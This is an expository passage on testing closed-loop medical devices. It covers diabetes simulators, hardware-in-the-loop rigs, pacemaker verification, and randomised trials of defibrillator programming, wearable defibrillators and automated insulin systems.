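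The best-known simulated patients come from the universities of Virginia and Padova. The UVA/Padova simulator has four parts, according to *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (2022): a patient, a glucose sensor, a controller and an insulin pump. The patient is a set of equations that track glucose and insulin as they move between compartments such as the gut, the blood and other tissues. In simplified form, the glucose balance is:

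change in glucose = absorption from food + release by the liver − use by the tissues − loss in urine

Insulin makes the tissues use more glucose and the liver release less. At each step of the simulation, the sensor model adds a measurement error, the controller sets a dose, the pump model delivers it under the skin, and the equations give the next glucose level. *Diabetes Technology* (2012) reports that a simulated day takes less than two seconds, so a developer can test a month of treatment on 300 simulated patients in about five hours.

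Each virtual patient is one set of values for the equations. The developers generated 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children by drawing values from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in one virtual patient and by 60 in another. If both start at 180 and the controller gives two units, the first ends at a healthy 120 and the second at 60, which is too low. Simulating the second patient would therefore reveal the error in a controller tuned to the first before it could harm a real patient.

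In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) reports that its output agreed with measurements from living subjects, and *Diabetes Technology* adds that the virtual patients covered roughly the range of variation seen in people. A few animals cannot cover that range. The study that tested whether the Jewel could detect and end fibrillation, for example, used seven pigs. The FDA also asks manufacturers to justify any animal model given how it differs from humans. Animals remain useful for effects that no one has modelled. A separate safety study of the Jewel in pigs found tissue injury, and the manufacturer had to run a second study to show that an approved AED caused at least as much.

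*Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the accepted version underestimated hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). A controller that gave too much insulin could therefore look safer than it was. In 2013 the developers changed how the simulator models insulin's action at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

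Neither version accounted for time of day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026). A 2017 version added daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. Researchers do not always use that version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version without the daily changes and lists this as a possible limitation of its simulations of several meals.

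The simulator also doesn't test whether the treatment target suits the patient, so a controller that reaches a target too low for that patient still scores well. Simulated users forget to announce meals only if the developer includes that mistake in the test.

### Real devices connected to simulated patients

A fully simulated test leaves out the equipment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real device to a computer model of the patient and run both in real time. To test a machine that gives fluid to bleeding patients, they might have its pump deliver the fluid into a measuring instrument. The computer reads the volume, calculates the simulated patient's blood pressure and sends a matching signal to the machine's pressure input. The machine adjusts the pump, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can test drug infusions and ventilators in the same way, with a model of how the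 body responds to the drug or gas.

This arrangement can expose faults that a virtual pump might not have, such as a slow start or a maximum flow too low to deliver the algorithm's dose. Engineers can also disconnect the sensor at the same second in every run and compare the device's responses. But the test equipment adds its own delay, which can make a feedback loop oscillate. FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers measure the equipment's accuracy and delays and allow for them in the analysis.

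The patient model is harder to check. *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a model's credibility as belief in its ability to predict for a given use, so a model may be credible for one device and not for another. A model for testing a ventilator, for example, may need to include the heart, because treating the lungs can affect the circulation. FDA recommends comparing the model's predictions with data not used to build it, and varying the uncertain values to see how much the results change. It also notes that developers generally use a simple model to design the controller and a more detailed one to evaluate it. If they used the same model for both, any mistakes in it would affect both the design and the test.

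FDA scientists have worked on this problem for intensive-care devices. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) covers automated fluids, drugs, ventilation and anaesthesia, and notes that the models can contain many unknown values and properties that change over time. *Accuracy assessment methods for physiological model selection* (Bighamian, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) addresses how to judge such a model's accuracy. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* (2024) argues that limited animal and clinical studies may not test a device thoroughly enough, which is a reason to build a model. However, the scarcity of data also makes the model harder to validate.

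Even an accurate model can give a misleading result if the test measures the wrong thing. The FDA warns that a closed-loop device can hold a measured variable steady while the patient deteriorates unnoticed. If a patient is bleeding internally, a fluid controller may keep blood pressure on target by giving more and more fluid, and it would score perfectly on a test that counted minutes in the target range. The FDA adds that automation can lead users to make errors no one predicted, so manufacturers may need to watch people use the device in real care as well as in simulation.

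### Proving a property of a pacemaker

Formal verification covers every sequence of events that a model allows, not just the cases that someone simulates. The engineer states a property, and a program called a model checker, such as SPIN, searches for any sequence that breaks it.

Take the dual-chamber pacemaker from the one-second example. Its rate limits are 60 and 120 beats a minute (1,000 and 500 ms), its AV delay is 150 ms and its atrial refractory period is 250 ms. One property worth checking is that no more than 1,000 ms ever passes between one ventricular event, natural or paced, and the next. If the last event was at time zero, there are four possibilities:

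- The atrium does not beat. The device paces it at 850 ms and paces the ventricle at 1,000 ms.
- The atrium beats at a time *a* between 250 and 850 ms. The device paces the ventricle at *a* + 150 ms or at 500 ms, whichever is later, and neither can exceed 1,000 ms.
- An atrial signal arrives before 250 ms. The device disregards it, and one of the other cases follows.
- The ventricle beats by itself before the pulse is due, so the interval is shorter.

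The property holds in all four. A model checker does the same search for software with far more states, and if a property fails, it can return the sequence of events that led to the failure.

The checker can find some dangers only if it also has a model of the heart. In some patients, a ventricular beat can travel backwards to the atrium. If this takes 300 ms and the atrial refractory period has ended by then, the pacemaker treats the returning signal as a new atrial beat and paces the ventricle 500 ms after the first beat. That beat also travels back, and the cycle repeats at 120 beats a minute even if the patient is asleep. Cardiologists call this endless-loop tachycardia. The pacemaker obeys both of its rate limits, so checking only those limits would miss the problem. The engineer has to include the backward path in the heart model and state a property that forbids the loop. Extending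 the atrial refractory period to 350 ms would break the loop, but the pacemaker would then ignore some genuine atrial beats.

The proof also depends on what counts as an event. If a damaged lead produces electrical spikes that the pacemaker registers as beats, the 1,000 ms property still holds even though the patient's heart may not be beating. It also holds if the pacemaker sends pulses too weak to make the heart muscle contract. No proof of this kind can establish that 60 beats a minute is the right lower rate for the patient.

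### Learned controllers in simulated patients

A controller that learns by trial and error cannot safely practise on people, so developers may need a simulator for training as well as testing. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (January 2026) combines a learned insulin controller, a method that plans doses from predicted glucose levels, and a safety limiter. Its developers tested it on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children using Simglucose, an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator that includes sensor drift and pump delays. They cite the FDA's acceptance of the simulator as evidence of its clinical relevance. But the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests, which does not mean that a controller that works in simulation is safe for people. The test also used far fewer virtual patients than the 300 in the full UVA/Padova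 population.

Training in a simulator adds the risk that the controller will learn behaviour that works only where the simulator is wrong. For example, if the simulator underestimates hypoglycaemia, the controller may learn to give insulin too aggressively, and more tests in the same simulator would not expose the mistake. Running the final test on a different patient model would be a stronger check, provided that model did not share the flaw.

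In its guidance on closed-loop devices, FDA gives no specific recommendations for machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss their test plans with the agency. As one example of what a manufacturer can do, the Jewel's developers collected the final test recordings independently of the training data and used only one recording per person. However, FDA notes that demographic information in the ECG database was limited, which makes it hard to tell whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients.

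Fixed limits around a learned controller are easier to verify than the controller itself. Engineers could prove that a limiter never allows more than a set amount of insulin in an hour, whatever dose the controller calculates. An upper limit would not protect a patient from a controller that gives too little insulin.

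## Randomised trials of defibrillators that decide to shock

To test whether patients live longer because a defibrillator acts, researchers run trials that randomly assign who gets the device or which settings it uses. Tests on recorded rhythms can only show how reliably the device recognises a dangerous rhythm. Randomised trials have confirmed that implantable defibrillators (ICDs) save lives in several groups of patients, but have also shown that an ICD can treat too quickly.

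### From a fast heartbeat to a shock

An ICD measures the interval between ventricular beats, which is 300 ms at 200 beats a minute. The physician divides the fast rates into zones, each with its own waiting time and treatment. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings one US clinic chose for each manufacturer's devices. The clinic's Boston Scientific devices recorded rhythms from 150 beats a minute but did not treat them below 195. From 195, they waited 12 seconds and tried pacing twice before giving a shock. From 220, they waited seven seconds and then charged for a full-strength shock, pacing the heart while they charged.

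Other devices count intervals instead of seconds. Suppose a zone starts at 188 beats a minute, so any interval under about 320 ms counts as short, and the heart is beating every 300 ms. With a setting of 18 of 24, the device detects a tachycardia when 18 of the latest 24 intervals are short, which takes at least 18 × 0.3 = 5.4 seconds. With 30 of 40, it takes at least 9 seconds. The device allows for some longer intervals because the electrical signals in fibrillation are small and uneven, and it may miss some of them.

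A high rate does not prove that the rhythm is ventricular. During exercise, or in atrial fibrillation (a disordered rhythm of the upper chambers), the ventricles can beat just as fast without needing a shock. Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, describe the tests that devices use to tell these rhythms apart:

- *Onset.* Ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, while the heart speeds up gradually during exercise.
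- *Stability.* Ventricular tachycardia is usually regular. If the intervals vary by more than a set amount, the device suspects atrial fibrillation and restarts its count.
- *Shape.* The device stores the electrical waveform of a normal beat and compares it with the fast ones. Medtronic's version holds back if at least three of the last eight beats match the template, and its standard setting counts a 70% similarity as a match.

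A device with a lead in the atrium can also compare the atrial and ventricular rates. If the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, the rhythm must come from the ventricles. If the rates are equal or the atria are faster, the device needs the other tests to decide.

Each test can fail, because atrial fibrillation becomes more regular as it gets faster and can be mistaken for ventricular tachycardia, and because some patients' ventricular tachycardia begins during exercise, when the heart rate is already high. Stricter tests prevent more needless shocks but also block more necessary ones. Many devices therefore do not apply the tests in the fastest heart-rate zone, where a missed rhythm is most likely to be fatal.

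Kolb, Sturmer and colleagues (2016), in *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks*, analyse the OPTION trial, which compared two sets of these tests. All 462 patients received the same model of ICD with an atrial lead, but only half the devices used the atrial signal to classify rhythms. Over 27 months, 4.3% of patients whose devices used the signal had an inappropriate shock, compared with 10.3% of the others. Deaths did not differ between the groups. Fleeman and Aleong cite pooled studies in which devices with an atrial lead had no such advantage, so the benefit may come from this manufacturer's algorithm rather than from atrial leads in general.

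When the ICD detects a ventricular tachycardia, it often tries antitachycardia pacing, a short, painless burst of pulses slightly faster than the tachycardia. In many tachycardias, a wave of electrical activity circles a scar, and a well-timed pulse can block its path. To give a shock, the device first charges a capacitor for several seconds. It then delivers about 800 volts for 5 to 10 ms, according to Clementy and colleagues. Most ICDs check the rhythm again after charging and cancel the shock if the tachycardia has stopped. After a shock, the device resumes detection in case the patient needs another.

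### Does having an ICD prolong life?

The first large trials enrolled people who had already survived a dangerous rhythm. In AVID, which had more than 1,000 such patients, 10.7% of those with an ICD died within a year, compared with 17.7% of those taking amiodarone, a drug that suppresses abnormal rhythms. That is one fewer death for every 14 patients who received the device.

Later trials tested ICDs in people who had never had a dangerous rhythm but whose hearts pumped weakly. Doctors measure this by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out, which is normally more than half. MADIT II enrolled 1,232 people who had survived a heart attack and had an ejection fraction of 30% or less. The ICD reduced deaths by 31% over an average of 20 months. SCD-HeFT (2005) also included people whose heart failure had other causes, and the ICD reduced deaths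 there too. Ventricular arrhythmias still killed 4.5% of its ICD patients, compared with 11.2% of those on placebo.

The DANISH trial (2016) enrolled 1,116 people whose heart failure did not come from diseased coronary arteries. Over more than five years, 21.6% of those with an ICD died and 23.4% of those without one, a difference that chance could explain. The device roughly halved sudden cardiac deaths (4.3% against 8.2%), which it was designed to prevent, but most deaths had other causes. Drugs had improved since SCD-HeFT, and most patients in both groups also had a pacemaker that coordinates the two ventricles, which probably left fewer sudden deaths for a defibrillator to prevent.

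These trials compared having an ICD with not having one. They could not show how long it should wait before treating.

### Slower settings

Cardiologists used to program ICDs to act early because they feared that a fast rhythm would get worse if left alone. PREPARE tested a slower approach in 700 patients. Their ICDs treated only rhythms of at least 182 beats a minute that lasted for 30 of 40 intervals, and tried pacing first at rates up to 250. In the first year, 9% of these patients had a shock, compared with 17% of a comparison group (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, 2026). But PREPARE was not randomised. The comparison group was 691 patients from two earlier trials, according to MDedge's *ICD programming safely slashes needless shocks*, and their care may have differed in other ways. The investigators also changed several settings at once, so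 the result does not show which of them mattered.

MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, randomised 1,500 patients to three kinds of defibrillator programming. None of the patients had yet had a sustained dangerous rhythm. The table gives the delay before treatment in each range of heart rates.

| Programming | 170–199 a minute | 200–249 a minute | 250 or more | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | 34 of 514 |
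| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 16 of 500 |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 21 of 486 |

Hazard ratios compare how quickly events accumulate in two groups. Over an average of 1.4 years, the hazard ratio for a first inappropriate treatment, compared with conventional programming, was 0.21 with high-rate programming (a 79% reduction) and 0.24 with delayed programming. Fleeman and Aleong give 0.21 as the figure for inappropriate shocks, but it also includes pacing. The distinction matters because conventional devices gave a lot of needless pacing at heart rates of 170 to 199 beats a minute, and a patient may not notice pacing.

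The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 with high-rate programming (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). Deaths also fell with delayed programming, but by an amount that chance could explain. The trial was designed to measure inappropriate treatment, its primary endpoint, and death was a secondary endpoint, so the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* (2012) calls the results "hypothesis generating".

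ADVANCE III tested the interval count by itself. It randomised 1,902 patients, including some who had already had a dangerous rhythm, to 30 of 40 intervals or 18 of 24. NEJM's *Longer Detection Time Helps Prevent Unnecessary ICD Shocks* (2013) reports 346 treatments in the group with the longer count and 557 in the other over about a year, a reduction of 37%. Pacing accounted for more of the reduction than shocks did. Patients with the longer count also had fewer hospital admissions, 42 per 100 person-years against 52, according to MDedge. They fainted slightly more often (3.1 episodes per 100 person-years against 1.9), which could be due to chance but is also what one would expect if waiting did some harm.

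### What the extra seconds accomplish

The slower devices did better mainly because they gave tachycardias time to stop on their own. A device that treats after one second cannot distinguish a tachycardia that would have lasted five seconds from one that would have lasted five minutes.

None of the trials tested a long wait during the fastest rhythms. In MADIT-RIT, even the delayed group's devices treated a rhythm of 250 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds. They waited a minute only at rates that patients often tolerate. The trials therefore support matching the delay to the danger of the rhythm, but not adding a human check, because the devices used the extra time to collect evidence and then acted by themselves.

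Bruce Wilkoff, who led PREPARE, advised doctors in an editorial to wait for certainty of detection, but warned that this would lead to "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias". Stuart quotes the editorial in *AHA*, a news report on MADIT-RIT. OPTION suggests how often that might happen. Its devices delivered 336 shocks, 91 of them at rates between 170 and 200 beats per minute. Experts judged 32 of the 91 inappropriate and 59 appropriate. An ICD with MADIT-RIT's high-rate settings would have delivered none of them. Some of the 59 rhythms might have stopped with a longer wait, because OPTION's devices treated after only 12 beats in that zone. But others may have been dangerous, and Kolb and colleagues caution that a trial with less than three years of follow-up cannot rule out harm over the life of a device. MADIT-RIT also excluded people with permanent atrial fibrillation,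 who are especially prone to inappropriate treatment.

Doctors were slow to apply the new settings to devices already implanted. Martini and colleagues cite a registry in which doctors reprogrammed 64% of older ICDs within 20 months of MADIT-RIT's publication, but set only 2% to the high-rate or delayed programming the trial tested. Their own clinic applied one protocol to every eligible patient. None of the 193 patients had an inappropriate treatment in the following months, compared with 2.4% of 254 earlier patients. The two groups came from different years, and nearly all were male veterans, so this is weaker evidence than the trials. The findings still suggest that a fixed algorithm can keep treating people by an outdated rule unless someone is responsible for updating it.

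### Pacing first or shock first

Pacing is an appealing first treatment because it puts little burden on the patient. In PainFREE Rx II, a randomised trial published in 2004, it ended 81% of fast ventricular tachycardias, or 72% after adjustment for patients who had many episodes. These successes include some rhythms that were about to stop anyway, because ICDs at that time treated early.

APPRAISE ATP tested pacing again with modern, slower detection. Schuger, Joung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients*, randomised 2,595 people at 134 hospitals. In one group the ICD delivered a single burst of pacing before any shock, and in the other it shocked without pacing first. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which setting the device had. Over an average of 38 months, 129 patients in the pacing group had at least one shock, compared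 with 178 in the shock-only group (hazard ratio 0.72).

Some of the other results were less favourable, as the American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) reports:

| | Pacing, then shock | Shock only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a shock by five years | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| Shocks per 100 patient-years | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Electrical storms per 100 patients | 5.3 | 2.3 |
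| Deaths by five years | 15.1% | 13.5% |

An electrical storm is a cluster of dangerous heart rhythms, usually defined as three or more in a day. Storms were about twice as frequent with pacing, which helps explain why fewer patients were shocked but the total number of shocks was not clearly lower. The difference in deaths could be due to chance. Pacing ended only 54% of the tachycardias and made 3.7% faster.

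The College still concludes that the trial supports considering an ICD that can pace. A patient who mainly wants to avoid ever having a shock would probably agree. The trial is less reassuring for someone more worried about a cluster of shocks. Some manufacturers are making pacing start earlier again. *Early is on time* describes Biotronik ICDs that can pace after only 12 of 16 short intervals if the rhythm is stable. Decision theory allows a shorter wait for a treatment that does little harm, but if pacing caused the storms in APPRAISE ATP, it does more harm than designers had assumed.

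### Do the shocks themselves kill?

If needless treatment caused the extra deaths in MADIT-RIT's conventional group, ICDs had been killing some patients. Clementy and colleagues think shocks do serious harm. They cite a study in which test shocks weakened the heartbeat of patients whose hearts already pumped poorly. The effect was still present after five minutes but gone after four hours. Among 68 people with ICDs who died suddenly in another study, 29% died after a shock that left the heart with electrical activity but no effective beat. An analysis of four trials found that the risk of death rose by about 20% with each additional shock.

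Sicker hearts produce more dangerous rhythms and so receive more shocks. In SCD-HeFT, the hazard ratio for death was 5.7 after an appropriate shock and 2.0 after an inappropriate one. Both kinds of shock deliver the same sort of current, so most of the difference must come from the illness behind the appropriate shocks. Some of the risk after inappropriate shocks may come from atrial fibrillation, their usual cause.

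Shocks from a faulty lead offer a better comparison, because a lead can break in a patient whose heart disease has not worsened. Fleeman and Aleong describe a study that followed 1,411 people with ICDs for about three years. Inappropriate shocks caused by atrial fibrillation were associated with a higher risk of death, but those caused by lead failure were not. This suggests that the shock is often a marker of illness, but few patients have shocks from a broken lead, so a study of this size could miss a moderate effect.

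Needless pacing is another possible cause, since conventional devices gave so much of it. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, found no extra risk among MADIT-RIT patients whose only appropriate treatment was pacing. The hazard ratio was 1.02, but the confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 2.88, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. In a more direct test, reported in *Myocardial Minimal Damage After Rapid Ventricular Pacing*, doctors randomised 150 people to two bursts of pacing or none during the implant operation. Blood levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, rose by similar amounts in both groups. APPRAISE ATP doesn't settle the question either, because its devices delivered one burst after a long wait, while conventional MADIT-RIT devices could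 pace repeatedly and after only a second or two.

Chance may have exaggerated the difference. Only 71 people died in MADIT-RIT, with 18 more deaths in the conventional group than in the high-rate group. Of those who died, 23 died of causes outside the heart and another eight of unknown causes. Ruwald and colleagues found that conventional programming still predicted death (hazard ratio 2.0) after adjusting for the treatments each patient had received. If those treatments had caused all the extra deaths, the adjustment should have removed most of the difference.

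Later trials have had mixed results. ADVANCE III found a hazard ratio for death of 0.87, a difference that could be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that ADVANCE III's shorter delays may explain why its result differed from MADIT-RIT's. The American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) reports that the longer count may have reduced deaths among the 545 ADVANCE III patients with a single-chamber ICD, but a benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence when the trial showed no clear overall effect.

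Changing the settings therefore probably doesn't halve deaths, although a smaller benefit is plausible. The argument for slower programming holds even without a reduction in deaths, because patients had far fewer needless treatments and neither trial found a clear increase in fainting or death.

### The same machine in public and at home

An AED can only help if someone is there to fetch it and attach the pads. Two large trials reached different results for this reason. The Public Access Defibrillation trial (2004) randomised 993 shopping centres, apartment complexes and other community sites. Volunteers at all the sites learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and those at half the sites also had AEDs. At the sites with AEDs, 30 of the 128 people who had a cardiac arrest survived, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. Only two of the survivors in the whole trial had their arrest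 in a residential building.

The Home AED trial (2008) enrolled 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack in the front wall of the heart but did not qualify for an ICD. Half received an AED at home, and a spouse or companion learned to use it. Companions of the other half learned to call an ambulance and give CPR. After about three years, 6.4% of the AED group and 6.5% of the comparison group had died.

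The AEDs had few opportunities to help. Of the 450 deaths in the two groups, the investigators attributed 160 to a sudden arrest from a fast ventricular rhythm. Of those arrests, 117 happened at home, and someone witnessed only 58 of these, or about 29 in each group. If an AED had saved a third of those 29 people, deaths in its group would have fallen by about 4%, too little for the trial to detect. Companions used the AED on 32 people. It shocked 14 of them, and four survived to leave hospital.

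The trial documented no inappropriate shocks, and four of the 14 people shocked survived, which is a respectable result for cardiac arrest. It therefore doesn't show that AEDs fail in homes, but that accurate decisions save few lives when the machine is in a cupboard and the patient is alone or asleep. An ICD avoids this problem because it is always connected, which is also the appeal of a wearable defibrillator.

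### Wearable defibrillators and the lives they may save

Doctors prescribe wearable defibrillators to people who may be at high risk of sudden death for only a few weeks or months. The best-known type is a vest that, like the Jewel, shocks automatically unless the wearer presses a button. Many of its users have just had a heart attack. Guidelines advise against implanting an ICD in the first 40 days after a heart attack, although the risk of sudden death is highest in the first month.

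That advice comes from two trials, DINAMIT and IRIS. In DINAMIT, investigators randomised 674 people to have an ICD within 6 to 40 days of a heart attack or to go without. Twelve people with the device died of an arrhythmia, against 29 without it, but total deaths were almost identical because more of the ICD patients died of other causes. In IRIS, which randomised 898 people, there were again fewer sudden deaths with an ICD but no fewer deaths overall (116 against 117). De Sensi and colleagues think that the patients most prone to arrhythmia soon after a heart attack are often also those about to die of heart failure or another heart attack. A shock may change how such a patient dies without prolonging life much. They also warn that doctors often have to guess the cause of an unwitnessed death, so the figures for each cause are less certain than the totals.

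Ursaru, Costache and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, argue for implanting earlier. Of 77 patients with a low ejection fraction after a heart attack, 74 ended up needing an ICD, so in their view the 40-day wait only exposed people to risk. But they had no comparison group, and their finding that nearly all these patients later qualified for a device does not show that having it sooner prolongs life.

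The VEST trial (2018) is the main randomised test of the defibrillator vest. It assigned 1,524 people to wear one for 90 days after a heart attack and 778 to go without. The primary endpoint was death from arrhythmia, which occurred in 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths from any cause were 3.1% and 4.9%. That gap was statistically significant by the usual standard, but it was a secondary result. Twenty people in the vest group had an appropriate shock, and 14 of them were alive at 90 days. Even if all 14 would otherwise have died, they were only 0.9% of the group, so the shocks would explain about half of the gap in total deaths.

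Supporters of the vest point out that many participants stopped wearing it. Only 12 of the 48 people who died in the vest group were wearing it when they died. When the investigators counted only the time people spent wearing the vest, the hazard ratio was 0.38 for death from arrhythmia and 0.25 for death from any cause. De Sensi and colleagues object that people who keep wearing a vest may also take their medicines more reliably, and that very sick patients take it off when they go into hospital. The hazard ratios support this objection, because a defibrillator can prevent only deaths from arrhythmia and so should reduce those proportionally more than all deaths. The reduction in all deaths was larger, which suggests that the people who wore the vest were healthier to begin with.

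Doctors and manufacturers also often cite the number of appropriate shocks as evidence. SCD-PROTECT followed 19,598 people in Germany who wore a vest for about two months. About 1.3% had an appropriate treatment and 0.5% an inappropriate shock. The device does detect and treat dangerous rhythms, but counting each appropriate shock as a life saved would exaggerate the benefit. Some of the rhythms would have stopped by themselves, as they did in the ICD programming trials. In a European registry, 12 wearers stayed conscious through 24 episodes of sustained ventricular tachycardia and pressed the button to hold off the shock. Some patients also die soon after a successful shock, as six of the 20 did in VEST.

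The vest's shocks almost certainly saved some patients' lives, because ventricular fibrillation kills without treatment, but without a control group no one can say how many. De Sensi and colleagues accept the vest for patients who already need an ICD but cannot have one yet, for example after an infection has forced surgeons to remove the old device. They object to its spread to nearly everyone with a newly weakened heart. In SCD-PROTECT, more than half of the patients with follow-up measurements recovered an ejection fraction above 35%, and only about a third of all patients went on to have an ICD.

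## Randomised trials of machines that adjust insulin, breathing, oxygen and anaesthesia

An insulin pump, ventilator or automated oxygen valve makes small adjustments all day, each of which can correct the one before, whereas a defibrillator may go years without acting. Investigators judge these machines on target control, meaning how much of the time a measurement such as glucose or oxygen saturation stays in the range that doctors want. They also judge them on patient outcomes, meaning whether people live longer, recover faster or have fewer complications. The machines usually achieve better target control than people do, but few trials have found better patient outcomes.

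### How an insulin controller chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they need a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, to cover meals and correct high glucose. Most automated insulin systems on sale are hybrids, in which the user announces each meal and a controller adjusts the insulin. About every five minutes, the controller receives a glucose reading and chooses a dose. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

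Engineers mainly use two methods. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control starts from the error, which is the current glucose minus the target, and adds three corrections to the basal rate:

insulin rate = basal rate + K₁ × error + K₂ × sum of past errors + K₃ × rate of change of glucose

The first correction responds to how high glucose is now, the second to how long it has been high and the third to how fast it is rising. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ determine how strongly the controller reacts to each. Medtronic used PID in the MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid system on the US market.

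PID controllers can give too much insulin because insulin acts slowly under the skin. Glucose can stay high long after the pump has delivered enough, and as the sum of past errors grows, the controller keeps adding more. Designers therefore subtract an estimate of the insulin on board, which is insulin the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used.

Model-predictive control accounts for the delay by forecasting glucose. The controller uses equations for how food and insulin affect glucose, similar to those in a simulated patient, to forecast the next few hours under many possible series of doses. It scores each forecast by how far glucose strays from the target, usually penalising low glucose more heavily than high. It delivers only the first dose of the best series and repeats the calculation at the next reading, so it can soon correct for a mistaken forecast.

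Developers can make either method more cautious, but this sacrifices some glucose control. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* describes a model-predictive controller that its developers had made less aggressive. In 36 adults, it still raised time in range from 61% to 69% and more than halved time below 70 mg/dL.

Control-IQ, a controller sold by Tandem Diabetes Care, calculates insulin doses within fixed limits. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it leaves the basal rate alone if the forecast is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL, raises the rate if the forecast is higher, lowers it if the forecast is lower, and stops basal insulin if the forecast is under 70 mg/dL. If the forecast is over 180 mg/dL, it can also give a bolus, but only 60% of the calculated correction and at most once an hour.

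### One five-minute decision

This example uses invented settings and a simplified model-predictive controller. One unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. Her basal rate is one unit an hour, her target glucose is 110 mg/dL, and she took three units with lunch two hours ago. If a dose wears off evenly over four hours, 1.5 of those units are still active.

The sensor now reads 200. The controller estimates that the rest of lunch will raise her glucose by 35, while the insulin on board will lower it by 1.5 × 50 = 75. Without extra insulin, her glucose should settle at 200 + 35 − 75 = 160. The controller compares several extra doses. The last column gives the result if she ate less than she announced and lunch raises her glucose no further.

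| Extra insulin | Forecast glucose | If lunch adds nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 125 |
| 0.5 units | 135 | 100 |
| 1.0 unit | 110 | 75 |
| 1.5 units | 85 | 50 |

One unit would bring glucose to the target, but would leave little margin if the estimate of lunch is wrong. If the engineers have capped extra insulin at 0.25 units per step, the pump delivers that plus five minutes of basal insulin, about 0.08 units. At the next reading, the new dose counts as insulin on board. The remaining need is 0.75 units if glucose has moved as forecast, and the controller gives less if glucose has risen less than that.

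A controller that ignored insulin on board would calculate a dose of (235 − 110) ÷ 50, or 2.5 units. Together with the 1.5 units still active, that dose would lower glucose to 35, low enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness.

Now suppose she is asleep and her glucose is 95 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. The forecast for 30 minutes ahead is 65, so the controller stops basal insulin. Half an hour of suspension withholds 0.5 units, which would have lowered glucose by 25 over the following hours. The pump can't remove insulin already under the skin, so it has to act on a forecast rather than wait for a low reading. But if suspension leaves a person with type 1 diabetes without insulin for many hours, they can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

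### Trials of hybrid insulin systems

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested Control-IQ in people aged 14 to 71 with type 1 diabetes. The control group also had a pump and a continuous glucose sensor, so the groups differed mainly in the algorithm.

The bionic pancreas automates more of the decision. The device described in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) needs only the user's body weight to start. The user announces a meal as "usual", "more" or "less" without counting carbohydrates, and the device immediately gives about 75% of the insulin it estimates the meal will need. The user can shift the glucose target slightly but cannot change a dose.

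People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but often need injections. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) assigned adults to an automated system or to their existing insulin treatment. Both groups used a glucose sensor. According to Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025), this was the first large randomised trial to show better glucose control from such a system in type 2 diabetes. An earlier study, SECURE-T2D, had no control group.

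| Trial | People | Length | Time in range, automated v control | Severe hypoglycaemia, automated v control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, type 1 | 168 | 6 months | 71% v 59% | None v none |
| Bionic pancreas, type 1 | 326 | 13 weeks | 11 points higher | 17.7 v 10.8 per 100 person-years |
| Automated delivery, type 2 | 319 | 13 weeks | 64% v 52% | One person v none |

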